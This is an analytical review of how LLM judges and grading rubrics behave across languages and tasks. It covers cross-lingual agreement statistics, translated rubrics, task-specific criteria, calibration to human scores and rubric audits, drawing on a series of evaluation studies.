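Translating the rubric lowers the average score by 0.2, and translating the answers lowers it by 0.3. Comparing only English answers under the English rubric with Finnish answers under the Finnish rubric would show just the combined gap of 0.5. The 0.3 drop may occur because the translations are worse than the originals, the rater is stricter with Finnish text, or the answers suit Finnish readers less well.

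Studies of LLM judges often compare scores across translations of the same material. This rules out the possibility that a system gave better answers in English, but it also hides differences in norms between languages, because a translated answer explains the same things as the original, and just as bluntly. A judge that didn't account for Finnish norms could give every Finnish translation the same score as its original and look consistent.

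### The same answers in 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) used five parallel datasets covering reading comprehension, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue. The datasets span 25 languages, though one has only four. Five LLMs judged the datasets' reference answers, either marking them correct or incorrect or scoring them from 1 to 5. The instructions stayed in English and only named the language of the material. The study therefore varied the language of the questions and answers while keeping the rubric's wording and the intended content fixed.

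To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the judge gives the same verdict on an item in two languages. Pₑ is how often it would do so by chance, given how common each verdict is overall. Agreement at the level of chance therefore gives 0. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

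These figures look alarming, but kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same. The chance and actual agreement below follow from the kappas and accuracy rates that Fu and Liu report:

| Judge and task | Answers judged correct | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 54.8% | 79.3% | 0.54 |

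GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages far more often than GPT-4o did, yet its kappa was much lower. Every answer was a reference answer, so an ideal judge would have called them all correct, leaving kappa undefined. The design also can't show whether a judge catches the same mistakes in every language, which matters more to most evaluators. Fu and Liu acknowledge that parallel sets of wrong answers are hard to obtain.

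GPT-4o still rejected about a third of the reference summaries, and its verdicts in two languages differed about a fifth of the time. The judges' verdicts usually matched their English verdicts more closely in European languages than in languages with little training data. On the maths questions, kappas with English were typically around 0.2, but one judge's kappa for Telugu was only 0.002.

More detailed level descriptions did not help. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o specific rules for each grade instead of a general scale, its kappa on reading comprehension fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Its average grade also rose from 4.57 to 4.67, so part of the drop in kappa may come from grades bunching near the top.

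### Choosing between two answers in English and Chinese

Benchmarks that pair an answer known to be better with a worse one avoid the problem of judging only good work. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used GPT-4.1 Mini to translate 419 such pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four LLM judges then chose between the answers in each pair. Both answers were in the same language, so a judge marking Chinese more harshly overall would not explain a changed verdict.

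Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the language changed. Swapping the order of the two answers in English changed a similar share, 12.1% on average, so many of the verdicts that changed with the language may have been close calls.

All four judges were most accurate in English, which close calls alone would not explain. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.9% in English to 71.7% in Chinese, and 14.1% of its verdicts changed between correct and not correct. So about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong, and only about 4% went from wrong to right. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most accurate judge, the figures were about 7% and 4%.

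Some of this loss may come from the translations. A translator can fix the flaw that made one answer worse, or make it hard to notice. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error and ran automatic checks, but did not have bilingual people verify the meaning. Leaving out the 19 pairs that the checks flagged reduced the flip rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

Yin also asked each judge to compare a good answer in English with its Chinese translation. The judges called 82% to 98% of these comparisons ties and chose the Chinese version more often in the rest. A preference for English text therefore doesn't explain why they were less accurate in Chinese.

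### How much of the variation comes from language

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four open-weight judges in 27 languages, using nine ways of writing the judge's prompt. They report η² (eta squared), the share of the total variance in scores associated with each factor:

| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Maths |
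|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.438 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| Judge and strategy in combination | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.297 |
| Language | 0.043 | 0.325 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Language accounts for 4.3% of the variance overall, about half as much as the judge and more than three times as much as the prompting strategy. The high figure for translation comes mostly from one dataset, the only one with machine translations instead of human reference texts. Without it, the figure falls from 0.325 to 0.030. That dataset covers only African languages, so its scores reflect real differences in translation quality as well as the judges' treatment of each language.

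The 4.3% figure is a poor guide to how much language matters for any one judge. Mehrabi and colleagues estimated it in a separate analysis that treated the effect of language as the same for every judge. If Yoruba lowered one judge's scores and raised another's by the same amount, the two effects would cancel. The datasets also covered different languages, and only Hausa and Swahili were in all four tasks, so the figure partly reflects differences in the material scored in each language.

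Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the output had opposite effects on different judges. Compared with the basic English prompt, it raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 and the two Qwen judges' by 0.20 and 0.10. On Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale, and Gemma's rose by 0.76.

These shifts may not come entirely from the rubric's language. Gemma gave unusually low scores under the basic English prompt, so almost any other prompt would have raised them. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some languages. The Catalan prompt that Mehrabi and colleagues print calls the judge an expert and asks only for an overall score, whereas the English one asks it to score each dimension first.

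Human ratings of the African translations suggest that the direction of the effect is real for at least some judges. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.455 with the human ratings when it used a translated rubric, and 0.406 when it used an English prompt written for foreign-language text. Aya's correlations were 0.219 with the translated rubric and 0.326 with the English prompt. An evaluator who translates a rubric therefore has to test it with the judge that will use it.

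Mehrabi and colleagues also found that kappa fell towards zero on their reference answers even though raw agreement was substantial, as expected from the calculation for GPT-3.5.

### Ranking systems in three related languages

Average scores may shift between languages without changing which system ranks first. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) examined rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues from identical settings, and GPT-5 mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language for grammar, readability, coherence and fluency.

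Chung and Freienthal compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and reported values of at least 0.70 for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, they reported −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and concluded that the judge's assessment of coherence does not transfer across languages.

Their own average scores for coherence do not bear this out:

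| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The same two models rank highest in every language, the same two rank lowest, and the middle two stay in the same order. Tau is at least 0.73 for every pair of languages, however one breaks the tie in Hungarian. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the judge ranks systems by coherence differently in these languages, unless the reported correlations are based on a different ranking.

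Rankings did change on another measure, which tested whether the judge could read a dialogue and work out the settings that had produced it. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.62 in Estonian and 0.34 in Finnish, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.36 in Estonian and 0.62 in Finnish. But each model wrote new dialogues in each language, so it may have followed its instructions better in one language than in another. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't completely rule out such differences in quality.

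The grammar scores show the opposite pattern. The judge ranked the six models identically in all three languages but scored every model lowest in Estonian. Mixtral averaged 1.63 in Estonian, compared with 2.32 in Finnish and 2.36 in Hungarian. The models may write worse Estonian, or the judge may be stricter with it. Three native speakers rated a sample of the Estonian dialogues, but nobody rated the Finnish or Hungarian ones, so the study can't separate these explanations.

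Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed its scores by less than 0.05, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues found large shifts with other judges.

### How often researchers check a judge in each language

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers from the main archive of language-technology research. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language. Two others report only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight report no direct check. Three of those eight used judges on languages with few resources, such as Nepali and Yoruba.

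By a count of the review's paper-by-paper annotations, 15 of the 23 checks covered every language in the study, three covered some, two covered only English, and three gave an overall figure without saying which languages it included. In one of the English-only cases, researchers built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

Even a check that covers every language may not show how reliable the judge is in each. One of the 15 papers reports a correlation of 0.948 with expert graders, pooled over English and German. If a benchmark is mostly in English, a pooled figure can stay high while the judge does badly in a language with fewer examples. A study of ten Indian languages gave separate figures, and agreement with people on direct scores was markedly lower for Bengali and Odia. The review recommends checking the judge and giving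 a confidence estimate in each language.

### Descriptors for English, French and German learners

Human raters may use the scale differently in different languages. The annotators of NVIDIA's multilingual data, for example, may have avoided the highest and lowest scores. Researchers need raters who score some of the same material to distinguish such habits from real differences in quality.

A Swiss project in the 1990s produced a common set of descriptors for foreign-language teaching. These are short statements of what a learner can do, and the Council of Europe drew on them for its framework of language levels. *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency* (North, 1996) reports the provisional results, and North and Schneider published a later account in 1998.

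The project began with about 1,000 descriptors in each of its two years and tested them in 32 workshops. Pairs of teachers sorted the descriptors into low, middle and high piles, and the project rejected descriptors that different pairs placed inconsistently. In the second year, the sorting also helped reveal translation problems.

Teachers then rated their own learners on questionnaires of 50 descriptors, such as "Can ask for and provide everyday goods and services", using a scale from 0 (beyond the learner) to 4 (clearly below the learner's level). About 100 teachers of English took part in 1994. In 1995 there were 184 teachers, of whom 50 taught English and the rest taught French or German. The teachers also rated learners on video, which let the project estimate each teacher's severity with a many-facet Rasch model.

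The project used 70 descriptors from 1994 as anchors in 1995 and removed eight whose difficulty had shifted. It then estimated the difficulty of 108 speaking and listening descriptors twice, once from the 1995 ratings alone and once with the remaining 62 anchors fixed at their 1994 values. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, which is good evidence that the descriptors kept nearly the same order and spacing when most of the ratings came from teachers of French and German. But removing the unstable anchors first would have raised the correlation, and a correlation can't show whether every descriptor was harder to meet in one language.

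Reading was less stable, and the project analysed it separately. At the advanced level, teachers who taught their native language rated reading descriptors as harder than other teachers did. North suggests that the two groups meant something slightly different by "understand" when the text was literature or otherwise complex, which is a small example of raters interpreting the same rubric word differently. North also found substantial variation across target languages, regions and mother tongues, but didn't interpret it, because these factors overlapped and many groups contained few teachers.

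### A test for rubrics used on AI outputs

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested translated benchmark questions for differential item functioning (DIF). They had about 100 models answer maths questions in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. Because a language may be harder for the models overall, the researchers looked for questions that became harder or easier relative to the others when translated from English. As the baseline for this comparison (the anchors), they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages.

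On average, 48.3% of the other maths questions and 31.8% of the other general-knowledge questions shifted significantly in difficulty. The highest rates were 69% for knowledge questions in Swahili and 63% for maths questions in both Telugu and Swahili. Questions varied even more between languages in how sharply they separated strong models from weak ones than in how difficult they were. Some questions may have poor translations, while others may test facts that the models learned mainly from English text.

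A rubric test could follow the same plan, with criteria in place of questions and outputs in place of models. It also needs a term for the rater, because nobody can mark completeness from an answer key. For criterion i in language l, the analyst could extend the many-facet model to

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δᵢ − α − τₖ − γᵢₗ,

where γ is how much harder the criterion is to meet in that language than in English, for an output of equal quality. The other terms are, in order, quality, difficulty, severity and threshold, as before. The anchors have γ fixed at zero.

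A rubric with five broad dimensions would leave too few anchors. An evaluator testing legal answers in English and Finnish might instead write 30 or 40 narrow criteria and choose the anchors in advance from those that experts can verify in either language, such as whether the reply states the correct deadline. Dhar and colleagues chose anchors by their stability, which is riskier because criteria that all shift by the same amount look stable relative to one another.

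Bilingual speakers could first sort the level descriptions in both languages, as the Swiss teachers did, to catch bad translations with little effort. Bilingual raters would then score outputs in both languages, including some with deliberate omissions that experts consider equally serious. The outputs should include answers to questions that Finnish speakers wrote themselves, because using only translated questions would hide differences in what people ask for.

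If the criterion "answers the question directly" shifts by 0.8 logits in Finnish, the evaluator can have the raters score the same Finnish outputs with the English rubric. If the shift disappears, the Finnish wording probably caused it. If it remains, the raters may be applying a different norm of directness, and the evaluator should ask them why they gave those scores.

### When a different score is correct

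Some rubric dimensions, such as arithmetic correctness, do not depend on local norms. If a judge accepts the answer to a sum in English and rejects an accurate translation of it in Telugu, one of the two verdicts is an error. Tone does depend on local norms, because an answer is polite only if its readers find it polite. A blunt reply might deserve a 4 in one language and a 2 in another, so a judge that gave both a 4 would be scoring the second too high. The rate at which verdicts change across translations is therefore a fair measure of error for arithmetic, but not for tone.

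How a judge should score completeness and safety often depends on where the user lives. A reply that fully explains eviction law in Texas is incomplete for a tenant in Berlin, even if it is in perfect German. But a Spanish-speaking tenant in Texas still needs Texas law, so a judge would be wrong to mark down the Spanish version for ignoring the law of Spain. Feuer and colleagues gave their judges a definition of safety that depends partly on what is legal, which also varies by place. Evaluators should therefore specify the audience in the prompt or rubric instead of leaving the judge to guess it from the language.

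An evaluator needs Finnish readers to check whether a lower score for tone in Finnish is correct. If they also find the tone worse than English readers find the original, the judge is probably right. If they find nothing wrong with it, the judge may understand Finnish well but apply English expectations. The multilingual review treats linguistic and cultural competence as separate for this reason, and cites evidence that LLM judges agree less with people on answers with culturally specific nuances.

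Even when scores in two languages are both correct, how they compare depends on how the evaluator defines the dimension being scored. If tone means how well an answer suits its readers, a 4 in Finnish and a 4 in English can mean equal quality, even if one text is much more direct. If tone means how formal the language is, the same two texts should get different scores.

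## Task-specific rubrics, common criteria and recalibration

Every remedy for a rubric that works differently across tasks keeps part of the scoring fixed and lets the rest vary, and the fixed part determines which comparisons the evaluator can still make. For example, an evaluator might write new criteria for every prompt and keep only the scoring formula, or keep the rubric's wording and convert the scores afterwards.

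### Criteria written for each prompt

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 grading criteria. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion covers one point that a grader can check from the answer alone and has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults. In a task about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, an answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical early-warning signs and 7 for at least two ways to adjust the timing of payments.

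A second expert reviewed and edited each list. Other experts later checked whether the criteria were well constructed, accurate and relevant, and approved 93.9% of them. They judged the criteria on the lists, so this figure doesn't measure whether the lists omit anything important.

An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To choose the judge, Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade two models' answers to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 agreed with them at 0.605, o4-mini at 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. The best judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was only moderate, although the criteria were meant to be objective.

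*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Its 101 prompts range from historical analysis to creative writing, and each has 20 to 43 criteria. One person wrote the prompt and criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the final version. These writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but were not specialists in every subject.

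In this benchmark the judge can also give half credit for partly meeting a criterion. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between judges and people with macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts each kind of verdict equally. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with half credit. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. But some of the gap comes simply from having a third option. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

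Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 4 percentage points. Having an LLM rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. This left agreement on yes-or-no verdicts at 0.51 to 0.56, not far above guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant.

### Why 80% in law and 80% in poetry can mean different quality

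The share of criteria that an answer meets depends on how good the answer is and how hard the criteria are. If the finance expert had asked for five early-warning signs instead of three, fewer of the same answers would have earned the 10 points.

Suppose that legal answers and poems could be placed on one scale of quality, θ, and that every criterion in a task has the same difficulty, b. In the simplest item-response model, an answer meets a share of the criteria equal to

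1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

If a legal answer and a poem each meet 80% of their criteria, both have θ − b = 1.39, where θ is the quality of the answer and b is the difficulty of the criteria. If the legal criteria have a difficulty of 1 and the poetry criteria have a difficulty of −1, the legal answer has a quality of 2.39 and the poem only 0.39. A poem as good as the legal answer would have met 97% of its criteria. The percentages depend only on the difference between quality and difficulty, so the evaluator still needs an outside link between the tasks to compare quality across them.

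The choice of tasks can also change the scores a lot. The best system on PRBench scores 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of each set, which Akyürek and colleagues selected by how badly 20 models had done, the best scores are 0.39 and 0.37. Different professionals wrote the questions and criteria for finance and law, so the similar scores don't show that the systems are equally good at both.

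Sharma and colleagues compare subjects and report that research agents cover 76% of what open-ended consulting questions require but struggle with technical precision. They infer that current systems favour creative synthesis over systematic work, but the consulting criteria may just be easier to meet.

Even the wording of a penalty affects the percentage. Suppose an answer earns 12 of 20 available points and makes an error worth 4. If the list has a negative criterion for the error, the usual formula gives (12 − 4)/20, or 40%. If the list instead awards 4 points for avoiding the error, the same answer gets 12/24, or 50%. Akyürek and colleagues propose a formula that measures how far the answer lies between the lowest and highest possible scores, which gives 50% under both wordings. But those two scores still come from one expert's list for one prompt.

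Criteria written for each prompt work well for comparing systems that answer the same prompts, because every system is judged against the same list. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a total score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish. They therefore mark criteria with a weight of at least 4, positive or negative, as mandatory, so that an evaluator can report results on those criteria separately.

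### General dimensions with task-specific additions

A layered rubric keeps some dimensions for every task and adds others as needed. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) built one for POLLUX, a benchmark of 2,100 Russian prompts covering 35 kinds of task, from writing code to writing fiction. The rubric has 13 dimensions for any text, 13 for particular styles such as journalism or official writing, and 40 for particular tasks. Raters score an answer on about 16 of these, mostly from 0 to 2. Two to five experts scored each dimension.

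An evaluator can use the task-specific dimensions to compare systems within a task and the general dimensions to compare tasks. But experts may apply the same general wording differently to fiction and code, and averaging the general and task-specific scores together distorts comparisons between tasks further. Suppose a system scores 1.8 on every general dimension and 1.2 on every task-specific one. With 12 general and 2 task-specific dimensions, its average is 1.71. With 12 general and 6 task-specific dimensions, it is 1.60, so the system appears worse at the second task only because that task has more task-specific dimensions.

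Martynov and colleagues tried to keep the general dimensions separate by merging pairs that at least three of five annotators expected to correlate. In the final data, no two dimensions correlated at more than 0.13. Different panels scored different layers, which should limit halo effects, but correlations this low are surprising and could also come from noisy ratings or a narrow range of quality. Such low correlations would also make an invariance test difficult.

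The benchmark reports scores for each kind of task, so readers can see how pooling changes a model's average. GPT-4o averages 1.44 on the 26 kinds of task that all seven models attempted, and 1.69 on the nine that only three models attempted. Pooling all 35 raises its average to 1.50, but comparing that figure with the average of a model that attempted only 26 would be unfair. Rankings also vary by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall average is slightly higher than OpenAI o1's (1.542 against 1.534), yet o1 scores higher on ten kinds of task.

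### Keeping only the criteria that judges can measure

Writing criteria is expensive, so some developers generate many candidates and keep the best. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects criteria by how consistently LLM judges apply them and how well the criteria distinguish between systems.

An LLM first sorts each query into one of four types, and the type determines the scoring rule. Questions about evidence get plain pass-or-fail scoring. For questions about decisions, criteria on whether the advice is actionable count five times as much as others. For creative requests, criteria on creativity count three times as much. For high-risk questions, violations lower the score by 0.3 or 0.5 points.

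Several judges then apply every candidate criterion to the outputs of many systems. The method estimates how measurable a criterion is as

(1 + number of outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of outputs).

The strictest setting keeps criteria whose estimated rate of unanimous agreement is at least 0.80. With three judges and 15 outputs, it keeps a criterion if the judges all agree on 13 outputs (14/17, or 0.82) but drops it if they agree on only 12 (13/17, or 0.76). An older rule required agreement on every output and kept only four criteria for creative work. The method needs at least three judges because, with two, unanimous agreement is the same as pairwise agreement.

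The last step chooses a small set of criteria that gives as much information about the systems as possible. In the item-response model, a criterion's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a system meets it and a is how sharply it separates better systems from worse ones. A criterion that every system meets gives almost no information, and for a given value of a, one that half of them meet gives the most. The software adds criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most information where the existing set gives the least.

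Selecting criteria this way makes the rubric much shorter. On financial questions about decisions, 49 selected criteria ranked 15 systems in nearly the same order as a separate half of the criteria did (a correlation of 0.95), while it took 131 randomly chosen criteria to reach the same correlation. On questions about evidence, it took 28 selected criteria or 51 random ones.

The measurability filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels on a legal benchmark from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The higher figure covers only the criteria that remain, so agreement can rise without any verdict improving. If judges match people 90% of the time on seven criteria and 50% of the time on three, they match 78% of the time overall, and deleting the three raises this to 90%. On the legal benchmark, measurability had a correlation of only 0.127 with human agreement. The LLM judges said yes 56% to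 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering does not fully remove this mismatch. Their kappas of about 0.97 on financial questions measure agreement with labels from other LLMs, not from people.

The evidence for task-specific scoring rules is weaker. When Chen and colleagues deliberately assigned the wrong type to 30% of the queries, the gap between the best and worst systems fell from 94.9 to 84.0 percentage points. But a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the scores are more accurate. On the financial benchmark, task-specific rules and plain pass-or-fail scoring had the same rank correlation with a human ranking of systems (0.883).

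The selection step makes scores a poor basis for comparing tasks, because it favours criteria of middling difficulty for the systems being tested. If an evaluator ran it separately for law and poetry, both sets would tend to contain criteria that about half the systems meet, so a typical system would score about 50% on each, even if the systems were excellent at law and terrible at poetry. Filtering by agreement also changes what a dimension measures, because judges may agree on whether a poem has fourteen lines but not on whether its ending works.

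### Locked wording and calibration to human scores

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present RULERS, a three-stage method that keeps the intent of a human rubric and converts the judge's scores to the scale people use.

An LLM first turns the rubric into a checklist with rules on the evidence each item needs. The software saves this checklist and uses it unchanged for every output in the task, so the judge cannot reinterpret the rubric each time. The judge then marks every item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages from the text, which the software checks against the original where possible.

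The third stage uses 200 outputs that people have already scored. A regression combines the judge's marks into one number for each output. The software then matches percentiles, so an output whose number is at the 70th percentile of those 200 receives the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. Doing this separately for poems and legal answers would largely remove any extra severity towards poems that the human scorers didn't share.

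On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.443 with the raw rubric to 0.712 with RULERS. The best alternative method for that judge reached 0.494. On summaries, however, the smaller Llama judge did better using a checklist without calibration (0.259) than using RULERS (0.206).

None of the other methods in that comparison were calibrated, and calibration alone can raise this measure substantially when a judge is too strict or too lenient. Hong and colleagues ran further experiments, including some that gave the other methods the same calibration, and report that calibration alone does not explain the gain.

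Calibration to human scores makes tasks comparable only if the human scores were already comparable. If the people who scored the poems were half a point stricter than the people who scored the legal answers, the calibrated judge will be too. The method also can't give a score higher than the highest in the calibration sample. If none of the 200 poems got a 5, a new system that writes much better poems can't get one either. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the calibration as systems improve, preferably with some deliberately strong and weak outputs in the sample.

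### Auditing a rubric against human choices

An evaluator can also use people's choices between answers to correct a rubric that must serve many prompts. *PReMISE* checks a rubric's reliability, how well it predicts preferences, whether its criteria are well formed, and whether a bad answer can exploit them. In the exploitation test, one LLM writes answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. For example, an answer might confidently state a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. A second LLM scores the answers, and a third, which isn't shown the scores, judges whether the high-scoring ones violate the criterion's purpose.

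The researchers audited rubrics from six automatic methods, and no method was best on every measure. The method whose rubrics gave the highest agreement between judges was not the one whose rubrics were hardest to exploit.

They then tried two repairs. The first drops criteria on which the answers people preferred don't usually score higher than the ones they rejected. A criterion on length, for instance, may separate many pairs of answers without favouring the preferred one. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The second repair rewrites criteria, for example by adding what not to reward or a maximum score for answers with a given fault. It reduced the share of successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519).

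Both repairs keep one rubric for all prompts, which helps with ranking systems or training on preferences. But each human choice is between two answers to the same prompt, so a rubric could predict every choice and still give scores that aren't comparable across tasks.

### Five grading methods on four benchmarks

These remedies add steps to grading, which can make it worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tested five grading methods. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one request. The other four have an LLM rewrite the rubric, break it into weighted subcriteria, check the required elements one at a time, or use software to optimise the prompt on synthetic examples.

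The benchmarks were school essays, answers to biology questions, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and chatbot responses to harmful requests. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from expert scores as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. The researchers used two methods on only two benchmarks each.

| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
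| Whole rubric in one request | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rubric rewritten by an LLM | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| One element at a time | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Optimised prompt | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

Giving judges the whole rubric in one request was best or nearly best everywhere. The more elaborate methods were much less predictable. The rewritten rubric matched this approach on essays but had more than four times its error on harmful requests. Checking one element at a time seemed to help smaller judges with the biology answers, for example reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

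Dev and colleagues emphasise that the simple method reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Those baselines used the same kind of single rubric with weaker models, so the reduction comes from the choice of judge rather than the method. The table's comparison between methods is better evidence for the simple method, although the judge models are now old.

Each benchmark kept its own rubric, so the results are not evidence against task-specific criteria. The biology benchmark had a separate expert list of up to 22 criteria for every question, and the simple method put that list into one request. An evaluator can therefore use experts' criteria and still keep the grading procedure simple.

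### Rubrics that judges write themselves

Letting the judge write the task-specific dimensions takes less work. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five LLMs write rubrics for chatbot answers, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries, then apply them. The models usually proposed five to eight dimensions, many of which matched those in the human rubrics.

Each model scored fairly consistently with its own rubric, whether or not the prompt included scored examples. GPT-4o's scores with and without examples correlated at 0.89 on dialogue but at 0.53 on biomedical summaries. Agreement between models was limited, so changing the judge would change both the rubric's questions and the answers.

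The models also agreed less with people than with themselves. Siro and colleagues report that when the models applied the human rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for chatbot answers and dialogue, about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. Every rubric included coherence, and the models' coherence scores were close to human scores for dialogue but not for summaries. Siro and colleagues suggest that coherence in dialogue depends on whether a reply follows from the previous turn, while in a summary it depends on the structure of the whole text. This fits the idea that the word means different things in different tasks, but the datasets also differed in their raters and the quality of their outputs, so the study can't establish that the difference in meaning caused the difference in agreement.

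### Clarifying a rubric without human scores

When judges disagree about part of a rubric, an evaluator may try to clarify the wording until they agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach in October 2026 with five current judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split the rubrics for three benchmarks into 75 clauses and identified those the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of these, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. As a control, it rewrote 23 other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way.

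They fixed their hypotheses in advance and used human scores only to assess the result. The table compares the original rubric with a version whose clauses were clarified. It reports agreement among judges as Krippendorff's alpha and agreement with people using each benchmark's own measure.

| Benchmark | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
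| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly made the judges agree more with one another. Their agreement rose by 0.074 more than it did after rewriting random clauses, so choosing clauses by disagreement mattered. But the judges came no closer to the experts. The decline on medical conversations was not significant after correcting for nine tests. On all three benchmarks, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

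A likely explanation is that the rewritten text resolves an ambiguity one way and every judge follows it, even if people would have resolved it differently. For example, an editor could decide that a relevant summary must include background, while the experts wanted only the news. However, those experts had worked from the original guidelines, so their scores could not be used to detect a clarification that improved on the guidelines.

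Like Chen and colleagues, Han and Kim used disagreement among judges as their signal, but they rewrote the disputed text instead of deleting it. With either method, an evaluator needs some human scores to check whether the new rubric still measures what people meant.

### If the rubric has to stay the same

Sometimes an evaluator can't replace a fixed rubric, for instance because a leaderboard already has years of scores based on it. The evaluator can keep the dimension names and numerical scale, and start by writing down what each dimension means for each task. A legal answer to a tenant might be complete if it covers every deadline, defence, document and exception that could change what the tenant should do. A bug fix might be complete if it handles every input that causes the crash. A poem might be complete if it includes everything the user asked for, even if it breaks off on purpose.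 At least two people who know the task should write and review each definition, then keep it unchanged throughout the evaluation.

The evidence for this step is indirect. Clearer instructions seem to have helped NVIDIA's annotators agree, although the team also discarded about half of the ratings. Experts mostly approved of the criteria that other professionals wrote for PRBench. But neither result shows that separate definitions make averages comparable across tasks, and separate definitions could make them less comparable if one is stricter than another.

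Next, the evaluator should give raters example outputs at every level in every task. The evidence for this step is more direct. Brief examples modestly improved agreement between judges and people on research reports. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, giving the judges five marked essays brought their marks much closer to the human average but did not help them rank the essays, so examples can correct how harshly a judge marks without helping it tell better work from worse.

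An example of a 4 for poetry may not be as good as an example of a 4 for law. One way to connect them is to define the levels by what the user still needs. A 5 could mean that the user needs nothing more, a 4 that a small addition would help, and a 3 that the user would have to ask again. People who know both tasks should then compare the examples side by side. This proposal is reasonable, but the studies above did not test it.

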